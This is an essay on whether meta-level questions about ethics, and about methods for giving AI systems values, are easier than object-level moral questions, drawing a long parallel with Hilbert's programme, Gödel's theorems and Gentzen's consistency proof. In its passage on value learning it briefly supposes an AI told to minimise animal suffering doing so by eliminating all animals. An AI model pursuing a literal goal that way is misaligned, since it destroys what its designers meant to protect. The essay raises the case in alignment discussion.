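# Are Meta-Level Questions About Ethics and Human Values Easier Than Object-Level Ones?

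## The claim and the terms it uses

An object-level question in moral philosophy is about what is good, right or wanted in some case or kind of case, such as whether eating meat is wrong. A meta-level question is about how people should understand, answer or decide object-level questions. Normative ethics, the study of which acts, rules or outcomes are right or good, deals with the object level. Metaethics and metaphilosophy deal with the meta level. Metaethics studies what moral claims mean, whether any are true and how anyone could know them. Metaphilosophy studies what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it go well.

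Some philosophers and AI researchers think that meta-level questions are easier than object-level ones. People have argued about particular moral questions for a very long time without agreeing, so it might be quicker to find the right way of answering them and then apply it. Supporters often cite mathematics as a precedent, because logicians settled what counts as a proof without settling every theorem. The idea also has practical appeal in AI, where a designer who cannot write down everything people value might still be able to specify a way of finding out.

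Whether the hope is reasonable depends a good deal on what "meta-level" and "easier" mean, and people use both words for several different things.

### One dinner, four questions

Two friends are planning dinner, and one wants to roast a chicken while the other thinks eating chickens is wrong. Whether it is wrong is an object-level question. Answering it requires facts about hens and farms, and a view of how much a hen's suffering counts. McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Metaethics and the conceptual ethics of normativity*, call this kind of inquiry applied normative theorising. Their example is what one ought to do about eating meat in the present-day United States.

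The friends might ask what makes any act wrong, which is a question of normative theory. Utilitarians say the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Deontologists think some duties and rights hold even when breaking them would do more good, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. Even if the friends agree on a theory, they may still disagree about dinner. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* article notes that two equally committed utilitarians can disagree about eating meat. They might differ over how much a hen feels, or over whether buying one bird changes how many a farm raises.

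When one friend says that eating chickens is wrong and the other denies it, the metaethical question is whether there is a fact that one of them has got right. Moral realists say there is. Non-cognitivists say that such sentences express attitudes, which are neither true nor false, so the vegetarian is doing something closer to booing. McPherson and Plunkett describe the aim of this kind of inquiry as explaining how people's actual normative thought and talk fits into reality. This aim is descriptive, so even if the inquiry succeeded completely, the friends would learn what they were doing when they argued, but not whether eating chickens is wrong.

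The friends could also ask about method, meaning how two people should settle a disagreement like this. They might trust their judgements about cases, derive the answer from principles, or adjust principles and judgements until they fit each other, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. They might also ask what they would both think if they knew more.

McPherson and Plunkett distinguish one further project, the conceptual ethics of normativity, which asks whether people ought to use the moral concepts they have or better ones. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's theory of moral terms succeeds if it helps explain how people actually think and talk. Peter Railton proposed "reforming" definitions of words like "morality", which succeed if people would do well to adopt them, even if nobody has ever talked that way. Philosophers routinely classify both as metaethics, but anyone who defends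 a reforming definition is already making a judgement about what people ought to do.

A philosopher can make progress on "the meta level" in several unrelated ways, some of which have little bearing on practical questions such as what to eat. This is fairly clear from the history of metaethics in the narrow sense. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Berkeley, John Stuart Mill, G. E. Moore and R. M. Hare were all utilitarians of some kind but held radically different metaethical views. J. L. Mackie opened a book with scepticism about objective values and spent the rest of it developing a utilitarian theory.

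Some philosophers doubt that ethics has a separate meta-level. Ronald Dworkin, whose argument Orsi (2020) examines, held that a supposedly metaethical disagreement is either about words or an ordinary ethical disagreement. Suppose two people agree that an act is right exactly when it maximises pleasure, but one adds that rightness is a further property which no natural fact amounts to. Dworkin thought the addition contributes nothing, so their remaining disagreement is about words. McPherson and Plunkett reply that two projects can share claims and inform each other while having quite different conditions of success. That seems enough to save the distinction, but it does not show that anyone can finish the meta-level project without taking sides on object-level questions.

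### What the claim says, and an early version of it

The claim is that a correct method or theory of values would give us the object-level answers, and that it is easier to find than those answers are. Either part could be false while the other is true. A metaethical theory might be fairly easy to find but have no implications for how we should treat chickens. The rule "do whatever is right" covers every object-level question, but it doesn't help anyone answer them, because applying it requires already knowing what is right.

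People usually test a proposed method on cases where they already feel sure of the answer, so the test depends on some object-level knowledge. The claim could still be true, because a few such cases might be enough to pick out a method that handles the rest. But if the vegetarian is sure that factory farming is wrong and her friend is not, they will test against different cases and pick out different methods.

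Luke Muehlhauser, later of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made an early version of the case in 2011. He wrote that many experts expected AI to begin improving itself explosively within 50 to 200 years, barring a collapse of civilisation, and that such an AI would determine the fate of the galaxy. Someone therefore had to work out which values to give it. Muehlhauser classed whether it should ensure animal welfare, and whether a growing human population is a good thing, as questions of applied ethics. He thought it more fundamental to ask which rulebook the AI should use for moral questions that nobody has met yet. He considered the metaethical questions of what moral terms mean, whether moral facts exist and what justifies one rulebook over another more fundamental still. He held that the answers to these would determine the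 answers in normative ethics.

This claim concerns priority more than ease. Muehlhauser thought philosophers were much too slow, and he wanted the problems solved in fifteen years. A bolder commenter saw no reason a sufficiently clear thinker could not finish a correct and detailed metaethics in a month.

Another reader objected that it is not clear that anyone needs to settle metaethics to get normative and applied ethics right, and asked why we shouldn't call for more work on those fields directly. The mixed group of utilitarians above supports this objection. So do non-cognitivists, who, according to Darwall in *Philosophical Ethics*, hold that their theory leaves normative ethics entirely unaffected. But Darwall adds that opponents of consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, have often drawn on metaethical theories to support their opposition. Specialists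 disagree about how much the fields should influence each other. *Ethics, Applied Vs. Meta*, a blog discussion, contrasts metaethicists who want normative ethicists to respond more to their results with the view that normative ethics should, for now, carry on as if metaethics did not exist.

The objection seriously weakens the idea that a theory of moral language or moral facts will settle the rest of ethics. It is less effective against the idea that a method would, because a method of answering questions is at least supposed to produce answers. Muehlhauser's question about what justifies one rulebook over another is about method, although he listed it under metaethics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose proposals for friendly AI had prompted the post, made a similar distinction in his reply. He thought he had basically covered what sort of stuff rightness is. The open problem was how exactly to construe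 what a person would want on reflection from the mess inside a human mind. He called that a moral question, not a metaethical one, which would make metaethics the easier part.

Later writers have taken both sides. *The metaethics and normative ethics of AGI value alignment*, a research agenda, repeats the idea that getting an AI's values right depends on many metaethical questions. *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI* argues that an AI that does what its users intend, and is at least as good at metaethics as they are, could do that thinking for them. This moves the problem up another level and requires someone who can tell whether the AI is as good at metaethics as its users.

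### Four things "easier" can mean

**Less to specify.** A short rule can have infinitely many consequences. The standard axioms of arithmetic fit on a postcard, but infinitely many theorems follow from them. In AI, this is the main attraction of value learning, which means having an AI system find out what people value instead of having its designers write a full list by hand. Muehlhauser and Helm explain in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* why writing the list by hand worried people. A self-improving AI might become too powerful to stop, so its goals would have to match what people want before then, and what people want is difficult to specify. Any list leaves things out. An AI told only to minimise animal suffering could do so by eliminating all animals. A list also commits the AI to its designers' current opinions, including ones they would later change.

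A value learner starts from evidence about people, such as their choices. Commenters on Muehlhauser's post suggested a toy version with Pac-Man, the arcade character who eats fruit and flees ghosts. The learner records many games, compares them with games played with random moves, and treats whatever happens more often in the real games as something Pac-Man likes. This method can be written in a few lines without listing what Pac-Man likes, but it assumes that he is good at getting what he wants. Evidence about people is harder to interpret because it can conflict. Many people eat meat and feel uneasy about it, for example, and a learner has to treat either the eating or the unease as better evidence of what they value.

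Perhaps meta-level questions are easier in the sense that they get **more agreement**, and people who disagree about cases can agree about theory or method. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey completed by 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers it targeted. The table gives the most popular answer to six of the survey's questions, counting everyone who accepted the answer or leaned towards it.

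| Question | Kind of question | Most popular answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trimester abortion | Object-level | Permissible | 81.7% |
| Capital punishment | Object-level | Impermissible | 75.1% |
| Moral realism or anti-realism | Metaethics | Realism | 62.1% |
| Eating animals and animal products | Object-level | Both permissible | 48.0% |
| Normative theory | Normative theory | Virtue ethics | 37.0% |
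| Which view of morality's nature | Metaethics | Naturalist realism | 31.6% |

The philosophers agree most on two object-level questions. Most are realists, but they disagree about which kind of realism to accept, with 26.6% favouring the non-naturalist kind. They also disagree about method. 70.9% considered conceptual analysis one of the most useful methods in philosophy, but 29.0% rejected intuition-based philosophy, a method used in much of ethics, and more opposed experimental philosophy than supported it. On eating animals, 26.5% thought meat impermissible but not other animal products, and 18.4% thought both impermissible. Specialists in normative ethics were only slightly more likely to reject meat than philosophers in general, at 48.7% against 44.9%, so expertise in theory has not produced agreement on this case.

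These figures are rough evidence. A question with five possible answers spreads respondents out more than one with two, most respondents worked in the United States, and a profession can agree for reasons largely unrelated to a question's difficulty. Still, the figures give little support to the idea that philosophers agree more on meta-level questions than on object-level ones.

**Better feedback on mistakes.** In mathematics one person can check another's proof line by line. *What are the leftover questions of metaethics?*, an online discussion, considers whether ethics has anything similar. One participant argued that people can compare rules of logic because they already know they want correct inferences, but that they don't know what they want from morality. Someone who had already decided to seek the greatest happiness of the greatest number could check moral theories in the same way,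 but most people have not decided that. Another participant added that most people get some logic problems wrong and that a majority vote does not define validity. Everyone might therefore agree on a method that nobody could check.

One kind of question can be easier than another in the sense that a small mistake does less harm. If someone wrongly concludes that hens feel nothing, the mistake is limited to hens, but a method that counts only the preferences creatures can put into words will also give wrong answers about infants and many others, including each new case. Mistakes at the meta level therefore look more harmful, which was part of Muehlhauser's worry about building an AI on one person's metaethics. A method that finds and repairs its own faults would be an exception. It might only need to start out roughly right, provided the part that does the repairing is sound.

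### Relocated difficulty

Suppose the two friends stop arguing about whether to eat the chicken and agree on a method instead: do whatever everyone affected would accept after learning all the facts and thinking it over. They still have to decide whether the hen counts as one of those affected. If she does, the method will probably rule out eating her. If she doesn't, the vegetarian has lost before the deliberation begins, except to the extent that the people included care about hens. The friends still have their original disagreement, but now it is about whom the method should include.

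Relocated difficulty is a disputed object-level choice that returns at the meta level as a choice of method, starting point or assumption. Muehlhauser raised a version of it in the discussion of his post. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what humanity would agree on wanting if it knew more and had reflected further. CEV takes human values as its source, so Muehlhauser asked what would happen if there were five other intelligent species in the galaxy. A defender answered that well-informed humans would probably choose to care about them. That may be true, but the other species would still depend on human goodwill, and whether they should have to is a moral question.

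Moving a dispute from the object level to the meta level can be useful. Replacing a thousand disputes with one is a gain even if the one is hard, and a choice may be easier to think about once it is explicit. A rough test is to show the parties which object-level conclusions each method leads to. If they then divide as they did before, moving the dispute has helped little.

Four questions help to show whether moving to the meta level makes a problem easier or only moves the difficulty elsewhere. They apply equally to David Hilbert's programme of proving mathematics consistent by studying proofs and to current attempts to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to automate it.

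- What did its supporters expect to become easier, and in which sense of the word?
- What did they have to assume? In AI the usual suspect is a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as a person's values or as good reasoning that observation alone does not supply.
- How would anyone find an error? An answer has to name something that could go visibly wrong, other than the method's critics disliking the result.
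- Which object-level disputes did it settle? A dispute counts as settled if people who began on opposite sides had reason to stop arguing, and not if one side wrote its own answer into the rules.

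## Hilbert's programme: proving mathematics consistent by studying proofs

The mathematical precedent comes mainly from David Hilbert (1862–1943), a German mathematician who tried to settle a dispute about infinity by studying proofs instead.

Mathematicians in the nineteenth century had come to rely on infinite sets, and this sometimes led to contradictions. Bertrand Russell, for example, derived one from the assumptions on which Gottlob Frege had based arithmetic. A single contradiction ruins a whole theory, because in standard logic every statement follows from it, including 2 + 2 = 5. L. E. J. Brouwer and Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl wanted mathematicians to give up several familiar ways of reasoning about infinite collections, all of which Hilbert wanted to keep. One was the principle that either every number has a given property or some number lacks it, even when nobody knows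 which.

Hilbert already had a method that worked for geometry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* explains that he interpreted geometry in the real plane, where a point is a pair of real numbers. A contradiction in geometry would then be a contradiction in the theory of real numbers. But that theory also had to be proved consistent, and there was no obviously safer theory in which to interpret it. In a 1917 lecture quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof Theory* (2018), Hilbert proposed studying mathematical proof itself, as a physicist studies the theory of his apparatus.

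By 1921 Hilbert had a two-part plan (Zach 2005, *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*). Mathematicians would first write classical mathematics as formal systems of axioms and rules. They would then prove, using very restricted "finitary" reasoning, that those systems never lead to a contradiction.

### Why strings of symbols looked safe

A formal proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The formulas may be about infinite sets, but the list itself contains only finitely many symbols. Consistency is therefore a claim about strings of symbols, namely that no list obeying the rules ends in a falsehood such as 0 ≠ 0. Metamathematics is the mathematical study of formal theories and their proofs, and Hilbert thought it needed only the kind of knowledge people have of strokes on paper. For example, anyone can see that the strokes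 11 followed by 111 give the same row as 111 followed by 11, without a theory of infinity.

So Hilbert expected the meta level to be easier to agree on. He didn't claim that it would help anyone prove theorems. Brouwer and Weyl accepted simple reasoning about finite strings, so if such reasoning showed that classical mathematics was consistent, they would have to accept the result.

Weyl replied that consistency is not truth, and asked why anyone should believe a theory merely because it never contradicts itself. Hilbert had a good answer for one large class of statements. Fermat's Last Theorem, unproved at the time, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Suppose somebody proves it in a theory that uses infinite sets. If the theorem were false, it would have a counterexample, which could be proved in the same theory by plain calculation. The theory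 would then contradict itself. So a proof by simple means that the theory is consistent would also show by simple means that the theorem is true.

Henri Poincaré had raised a different worry in 1906 about an early sketch of Hilbert's programme. Hilbert's argument for the consistency of arithmetic used mathematical induction, which was one of the principles that needed defending. Induction is the principle that a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and, whenever it holds of one number, also holds of the next. Hilbert later allowed himself induction only for properties that one can check by calculation in each case, but he was still relying on some mathematics at the meta level.

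### How a consistency proof was meant to work

Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, works through Hilbert's preferred method for proving arithmetic consistent. It starts with statements like 7 + 5 = 12, which do not contain "every number" or "some number". People can check these by calculation. The axioms of this simple part are all true, and its one rule, which derives B from A and "if A then B", never leads from truths to a falsehood. So 0 ≠ 0, which is false, has no proof in this part of arithmetic.

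The phrase "some number" causes trouble because finding the number might mean searching forever. Hilbert replaced such phrases with terms meaning, roughly, "the least number with property A, if there is one". Nobody can calculate the value of every such term, but any particular proof contains only finitely many of them. Suppose a claimed proof of 0 ≠ 0 contains just one.

1. Put 0 in place of the term throughout. If all the axioms used still come out true, there is now a proof of 0 ≠ 0 from simple truths, which is impossible.
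2. If an axiom comes out false, it has the form "if k has property A, then 0 has property A", where k is some particular number. It can only be false because k has the property and 0 lacks it.
3. Check the numbers from 1 up to k, find the least one that has the property, and put that in place of the term instead. Every axiom now comes out true, which is impossible for the same reason as before. So there was never any such proof.

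Real proofs can contain many of these terms, nested inside one another, and correcting the guess for one may spoil the guess for another. The method then revises its guesses, and it must be shown that the revising eventually stops. Wilhelm Ackermann, Hilbert's student, thought he had proved this. In 1928 Hilbert told an international congress that the consistency of number theory had been established. His assistant Paul Bernays, who had gone over Ackermann's proof repeatedly, still thought it correct in April 1931. John von Neumann then found a counterexample to the procedure.

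This episode counts somewhat against the idea that mistakes at the meta level are easy to spot. The subject was the exact checking of proofs, but Ackermann's own argument was written in ordinary mathematical prose, and experts misjudged it for years. They became suspicious because of a theorem which implied that an argument like his could not work.

### Gödel's two theorems

Kurt Gödel announced the first of his incompleteness theorems in September 1930, at a conference in Königsberg. He had been trying to advance Hilbert's programme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, both theorems apply to theories that meet three conditions. The theory must be formal, so that a machine could check whether something is an axiom or a correct step. It must also be consistent and contain a certain amount of elementary arithmetic. The first theorem requires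 only Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms about zero, successor (the next number), addition and multiplication.

The first theorem is that any such theory is incomplete, meaning that some sentence in its language can be neither proved nor refuted in it. The second is that such a theory cannot prove its own consistency, provided it includes a little more arithmetic. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the whole numbers, which adds induction for every formula to the seven axioms.

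The proof of the first theorem for a theory T goes roughly as follows.

1. Give every formula and every proof a code number, so that a machine can go from the string to the number and back. Statements about proofs then become statements about numbers.
2. Checking a proof is mechanical, so it corresponds to a calculation. For any numbers p and q, T can prove "p is the code of a proof of formula q" if that is correct, and can refute it if it is not.
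3. Construct a sentence G for which T proves this equivalence: G holds if and only if no number is the code of a proof of G. This looks like cheating, but it is no stranger than writing a computer program that prints its own text.
4. Suppose G has a proof in T. That proof has a code number, and by step 2 T can verify that it is the code of a proof of G. So T proves that G has a proof, which by step 3 amounts to proving the negation of G, and T is inconsistent.
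5. Suppose the negation of G has a proof in T. Then T proves that some number is the code of a proof of G. If T is consistent, no number is, and T can verify this separately for 0, for 1, for 2 and so on. T would be insisting that there is such a number while ruling out each candidate.

A theory of the kind described in step 5 is peculiar but not contradictory, so Gödel had to assume that T was not such a theory. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser modified Gödel's sentence so that assuming consistency alone was enough. If T is consistent, G is also true, since no number is the code of a proof of G.

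The theorem concerns one formal theory at a time. It does not show, as people sometimes assume, that there are truths nobody can ever prove. Anyone can add G to T as a new axiom and then prove G in one line. The enlarged theory then has an unprovable sentence of its own, as does every other formal extension of T.

The second theorem, that a consistent T does not prove its own consistency, takes one more step. The reasoning in step 4 is elementary enough to carry out within T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved that it was consistent, it would prove G, and step 4 shows that a consistent T does not.

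Hilbert needed a weak theory that everyone trusted to prove a strong one consistent. He didn't need a theory to prove its own consistency, and such a proof would have been of little use, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. But all the finitary methods that his group had been using can be carried out in PA. If they were enough to prove PA consistent, PA would prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out. They can't prove the consistency of set theory either, because set theory includes PA.

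There are ways to resist this conclusion. Gödel at first left open that there might be finitary methods that no formal version of PA captures, although hardly anyone has thought so since about 1934. Michael Detlefsen argued that other formulas express "T is consistent" equally well, and that some of them are provable in T. For example, one can count a formula as proved only if no proof of its negation has a smaller code number. T can then easily prove that it never "proves" a contradiction. This seems to build the desired answer into the definition of proof, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that Hilbert would have accepted it.

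### Adding consistency as an axiom

A natural response is to add what is missing. If PA does not prove its own consistency, we can make that an axiom:

- PA₀ is PA.
- PA₁ is PA₀ plus "PA₀ is consistent".
- PA₂ is PA₁ plus "PA₁ is consistent", and so on.

Each theory proves the consistency of the one before it, but not its own. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes that each is strictly stronger than the last, by the second incompleteness theorem. The chain cannot reassure somebody who doubts PA, because the axioms of PA₁ include all of PA's.

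In his 1939 dissertation, Alan Turing asked what happens if the chain continues past all the finite stages. The theory at stage ω, the first infinite stage, collects everything from the stages before it, and stage ω + 1 adds that this collection is consistent. Turing proved that any true statement that every number passes some mechanical check is provable at stage ω + 1, provided that one describes the stages suitably. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is such a statement if it is true. Turing's result makes it look as if mathematicians could discover all such truths just by repeatedly affirming that their theories are consistent.

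Unfortunately, the proof's success depends entirely on how the stages are described. A theory with infinitely many axioms needs a rule for listing them, and Turing's proof uses a peculiar rule tailored to each statement. The rule correctly describes the stages only if the statement is true, so to trust the proof of Goldbach's conjecture, one would already have to know that the conjecture is true. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) calls the theorem "of no value". In 1962 Solomon Feferman extended it to every true sentence of arithmetic, using a stronger principle than consistency. But *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) points out that no single description of the stages could work for all the true statements, even of Turing's simple kind, because it would give a formal theory that proved every one of them, which Gödel had shown to be impossible.

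The question of whether Goldbach's conjecture is true becomes a question about which axioms to accept, an unusually clear case of difficulty moving from one question to another.

### Gentzen's proof and its extra principle

Gerhard Gentzen did prove PA consistent in 1936, by going slightly beyond the methods Hilbert had allowed. He had to show that a process of rewriting proofs can't go on forever, a problem similar to Ackermann's.

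The easiest way to show that a process stops is to attach a whole number to each step and show that the number always falls. Sometimes a single number isn't enough, and Zach explains how to use pairs. The pair with the smaller first number is smaller, and if the first numbers are equal, the pair with the smaller second number is smaller. A process can go from (2, 1) to (2, 0) and then to (1, 1,000,000), which is still a step down even though the second number jumps. The process must eventually stop, because the second number can fall only finitely many times before the first has to fall, and the first can fall only finitely many times.

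The same argument works for triples, quadruples and so on. Mathematicians use ordinals to measure how long such orderings are. The whole numbers have ordinal ω, pairs have ω², and finite sequences of any length, suitably ordered, have ω to the power ω. Repeating the exponentiation gives ever larger ordinals, and the smallest ordinal larger than all of these is ε₀ (epsilon-zero).

Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every supposed proof of a contradiction in PA. He gave a mechanical way of turning any such proof into another with a smaller ordinal. If there were one proof of a contradiction, there would be an endless series of them with ever smaller ordinals. But no series of ordinals can decrease forever, so PA is consistent.

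Gentzen needed only finite expressions that name the ordinals and a mechanical rule for comparing two expressions. Everything in the proof is finitary except the principle that a decreasing series of these ordinals always ends, which logicians call induction up to ε₀. A smaller ordinal would not have been enough, because PA itself proves the corresponding principle for every ordinal below ε₀, and so would have proved its own consistency.

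Whether this should reassure anyone depends on how obvious the extra principle is. Gentzen called it "indisputable", and Gaisi Takeuti later defended it with thought experiments about concrete descending series, but William Tait put the limit of finitary reasoning at ω^ω, far below ε₀. The trade has some merit, since PA allows induction for formulas of any complexity, while Gentzen used it only for properties that one can calculate, though along a much longer ordering. Still, it is hard to imagine someone who seriously doubted that PA was consistent but felt sure of induction up to ε₀.

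An earlier result may have done more to settle the original dispute. In 1933 Gödel and Gentzen independently found a way to translate every proof in classical arithmetic into a proof that obeys Brouwer's stricter logic. The translation leaves 1 ≠ 1 unchanged, so if classical arithmetic were inconsistent, Brouwer's would be too. His followers could still think that classical mathematicians misunderstood "there is a number", but they no longer had any reason to think classical arithmetic was more likely to be inconsistent than their own.

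The theory of the real numbers was more important in practice, and Gentzen wrote in 1938 that it still lacked a consistency proof. Later logicians found that the full theory is mostly unnecessary. According to *Proof theory* (Sieg 1998), most of classical analysis can be developed in theories that are conservative over first-order arithmetic or parts of it, meaning that they prove no arithmetical statements that arithmetic couldn't already prove. Hilbert would presumably have welcomed this result, although he also wanted a guarantee that arithmetic itself is consistent.

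### What the study of proofs did settle

The programme achieved something valuable even though its main plan failed. Before this period, "proof" meant roughly whatever convinced competent mathematicians. Proof in a formal theory now has an exact definition, and a machine can check whether a list of formulas meets it. People who disagree about whether PA's axioms are true therefore have no need to argue about whether a given list is a proof in PA.

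Gödel also proved that every valid sentence of first-order logic has a formal proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* gives this result, the completeness theorem, as the main result of his 1929 dissertation. First-order logic covers reasoning with "and", "not", "if", "every" and "some" about the individuals in some domain. A sentence is valid if it is true whatever its other words stand for, like "if every hen is a bird and Clara is a hen, then Clara is a bird". The completeness theorem doesn't conflict with the incompleteness theorems, because everything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic can be proved from them, but those axioms don't settle every question about numbers.

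Checking a proof is very different from finding one. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is valid. Their proofs required an exact definition of a mechanical procedure, and the definitions that Gödel, Church and Turing proposed separately turned out to be equivalent. One way to prove the result uses Robinson arithmetic, which has only seven axioms, so they can be joined into a single sentence. A sentence B is then provable in Robinson arithmetic exactly when "if these axioms hold, then B" is valid. A procedure for deciding validity would therefore also decide what is provable in Robinson arithmetic, and an argument much like Gödel's shows that no mechanical procedure can do that.

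A machine can list all possible proofs one after another, so if a sentence is valid, its proof will eventually turn up. If the sentence isn't valid, the machine may run forever, and there is no general way to tell when to stop it. As supporters of the meta level say, logicians settled what counts as a proof without settling every theorem. But a perfect test for proofs didn't give them a general method for deciding whether a sentence has one. Whether ethics could have a similar test is a separate question.

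Some areas of mathematics do have a decision procedure. Alfred Tarski published one in 1948 for first-order statements about the addition and multiplication of real numbers, and he showed that Euclidean geometry is decidable as well. Given enough time, a machine can answer every question of this kind. This is probably the best example in mathematics of a meta-level result that settles a whole field of object-level questions.

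A small change to a question can also determine whether a general procedure exists for answering it, and the effect is hard to predict. The equation x² + y² = 3 has infinitely many solutions in the real numbers but none in the whole numbers. Tarski's procedure can determine whether any polynomial equation has a solution in the real numbers. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a procedure that would do the same for whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, completing work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, proved that none exists.

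Studying proofs sometimes shows that a question can't be settled from the usual axioms. The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Gödel showed that the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, do not refute the hypothesis if they are consistent, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that they do not prove it either, although they are more than enough for all ordinary mathematics. These results gave mathematicians an excellent reason to stop looking for a proof or refutation from ZFC, but brought them no closer to knowing whether the hypothesis was true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says there is no indication whether it is true, false or neither.

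### Where the axioms come from

Checking a proof by machine shows that the theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are any good. Consistency is a weak test of that. By Gödel's second theorem, if PA is consistent, then so is PA plus "PA is inconsistent". That theory would even pass Hilbert's test for statements like Fermat's, as any consistent theory with enough arithmetic does. But one of its theorems, that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA, is false. People who reject the theory do so because they disagree with what follows from it.

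Hilbert knew he needed more than consistency. He thought mathematicians should choose systems that are simple, uniform and fruitful and that fit mathematical practice. Weyl would have added usefulness in physics. Gödel in 1947, and later the philosopher Penelope Maddy, held that mathematicians may accept axioms partly for their consequences. On this view, axioms justify theorems, and theorems that mathematicians have independent reason to believe also help justify the axioms.

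Some results in logic make the second direction quite exact. In 1872 Richard Dedekind observed that his principle of continuity, which says in effect that the line of real numbers has no gaps, is equivalent to a familiar theorem of analysis, that every increasing sequence with an upper bound has a limit. Anyone who is sure of the theorem must therefore accept the principle. Reverse mathematics, a research programme that Harvey Friedman and Stephen Simpson began about a century later, looks for such equivalences systematically. Researchers take a theorem and work out which axioms about the existence of sets are needed to prove it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem is very often equivalent to those axioms over a weaker theory, and the same few systems of axioms keep turning up.

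This kind of support is harder to use where mathematicians lack firm opinions about the theorems. For decades they wanted to know whether all projective sets, which are sets of real numbers with fairly simple definitions, have a well-defined size in Henri Lebesgue's sense. ZFC does not settle the question. In the 1980s Donald Martin, John Steel and Hugh Woodin proved that all projective sets do, assuming that certain extremely large infinite sets exist. Many set theorists find that assumption plausible, but it remains more controversial than ZFC. If the result counts in favour of the assumption, it does so only for people who already thought that sets with simple definitions ought to behave well.

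## Attempts to give ethics a method of proof

Logicians have an exact test of whether a list of formulas is a proof. In his 2019 post *Metalignment*, Guillaume Corlouer proposed looking for something comparable in ethics. He thought that people who reason about ethics are approximating an ideal procedure that nobody has written down. One of his models for it was the derivation of theorems from axioms. The other was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every hypothesis a computer could run and gives simpler ones more weight. With such a procedure for ethics, people could sort existing theories and come up with better ones.

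Corlouer hoped this would help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right goals. His moral views had changed as he argued and learned more, and he thought they had improved, so he trusted his later views over his present ones. An AI that went through the same process could update its goals along the way, while people consulted it and followed its reasoning. He also pointed out that existing approaches, such as having an AI learn and combine people's preferences, already rest on moral views that may be wrong.

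He had many doubts about the project. He thought that one ethical theory might be better than another only for a particular kind of creature, that the work might take too long, and that ethics might be too fuzzy to formalise. One reader said he had heard several people suggest an axiomatic ethics, but none had suggested any axioms.

Corlouer listed some tests for an ethical theory. One is that it should make sense given known physics, which rules out maximising the number of ten-dimensional pink unicorns. Another is that it should apply to many kinds of physical system, not just humans, but vegetarians already make much the same claim about hens in object-level arguments.

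Corlouer called his ideal procedure "metaethics". Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, replied that the procedure belonged to metaphilosophy, which he had wanted alignment researchers to study for some time. Corlouer accepted this but thought metaethics and metaphilosophy were connected. If moral claims only express feelings, for example, then moral reasoning may be a sophisticated way of rationalising those feelings, and there is less reason to expect that any procedure will find the best theory.

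### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004) argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept, on pain of self-contradiction, that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. *Foundations of Ethical Rationalism* (1994), a dissertation defending Gewirth, adds that all more particular moral truths can be justified by appeal to the principle. If this were right, ethics would have something like an axiom that nobody could coherently reject.

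The argument is in the first person, because it concerns what an agent has to accept from his or her own point of view. Its main steps are these:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose that I have chosen.
2. I regard this purpose as good, at least in the sense that I value achieving it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
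5. So I have a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. The same is true of every agent, so every agent has this right.

The friend who wants roast chicken can easily accept the first four steps, because he values his dinner and can't cook it if somebody locks him up. Step 5 is harder to accept because it concerns what other people ought to do. Gewirth held that step 6 is pure logic and needs no moral principle of its own.

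Philosophers have argued about this for decades. In *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, Deryck Beyleveld says he has built his academic career around analysing and defending Gewirth's argument since discovering his work 33 years earlier.

### The version a computer can check

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated the argument into Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof and can find some of the steps itself. Its logic is higher-order, so it allows statements about properties and propositions as well as about individuals. Within it they defined a logic of obligation devised by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, in which O(A | B) means that A ought to be the case given B. The condition matters because some duties arise only when someone has broken another one.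 You ought not to break your neighbour's window, but if you do, you ought to pay for it. Simpler logics of obligation produce paradoxes in such cases.

They also needed a way to represent "I". They borrowed one from the philosopher David Kaplan, who called a sentence valid if it is true whenever anyone says it. "I am here now" passes this test, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used this kind of validity for what Gewirth thought every agent must accept. An agent, in their version, is anyone who acts on some purpose. They then assumed the following:

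- Anyone who is an agent is essentially an agent.
- If someone acts on a purpose, it is good for them.
- If a purpose is good for someone, anything they need for it is good for them too.
- Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose.
- Everyone could have freedom and well-being, and everyone could lack them.
- If A is possible, then A ought to be the case, given that A is necessarily good for the agent.
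- If A ought to be the case, then A ought to be possible.
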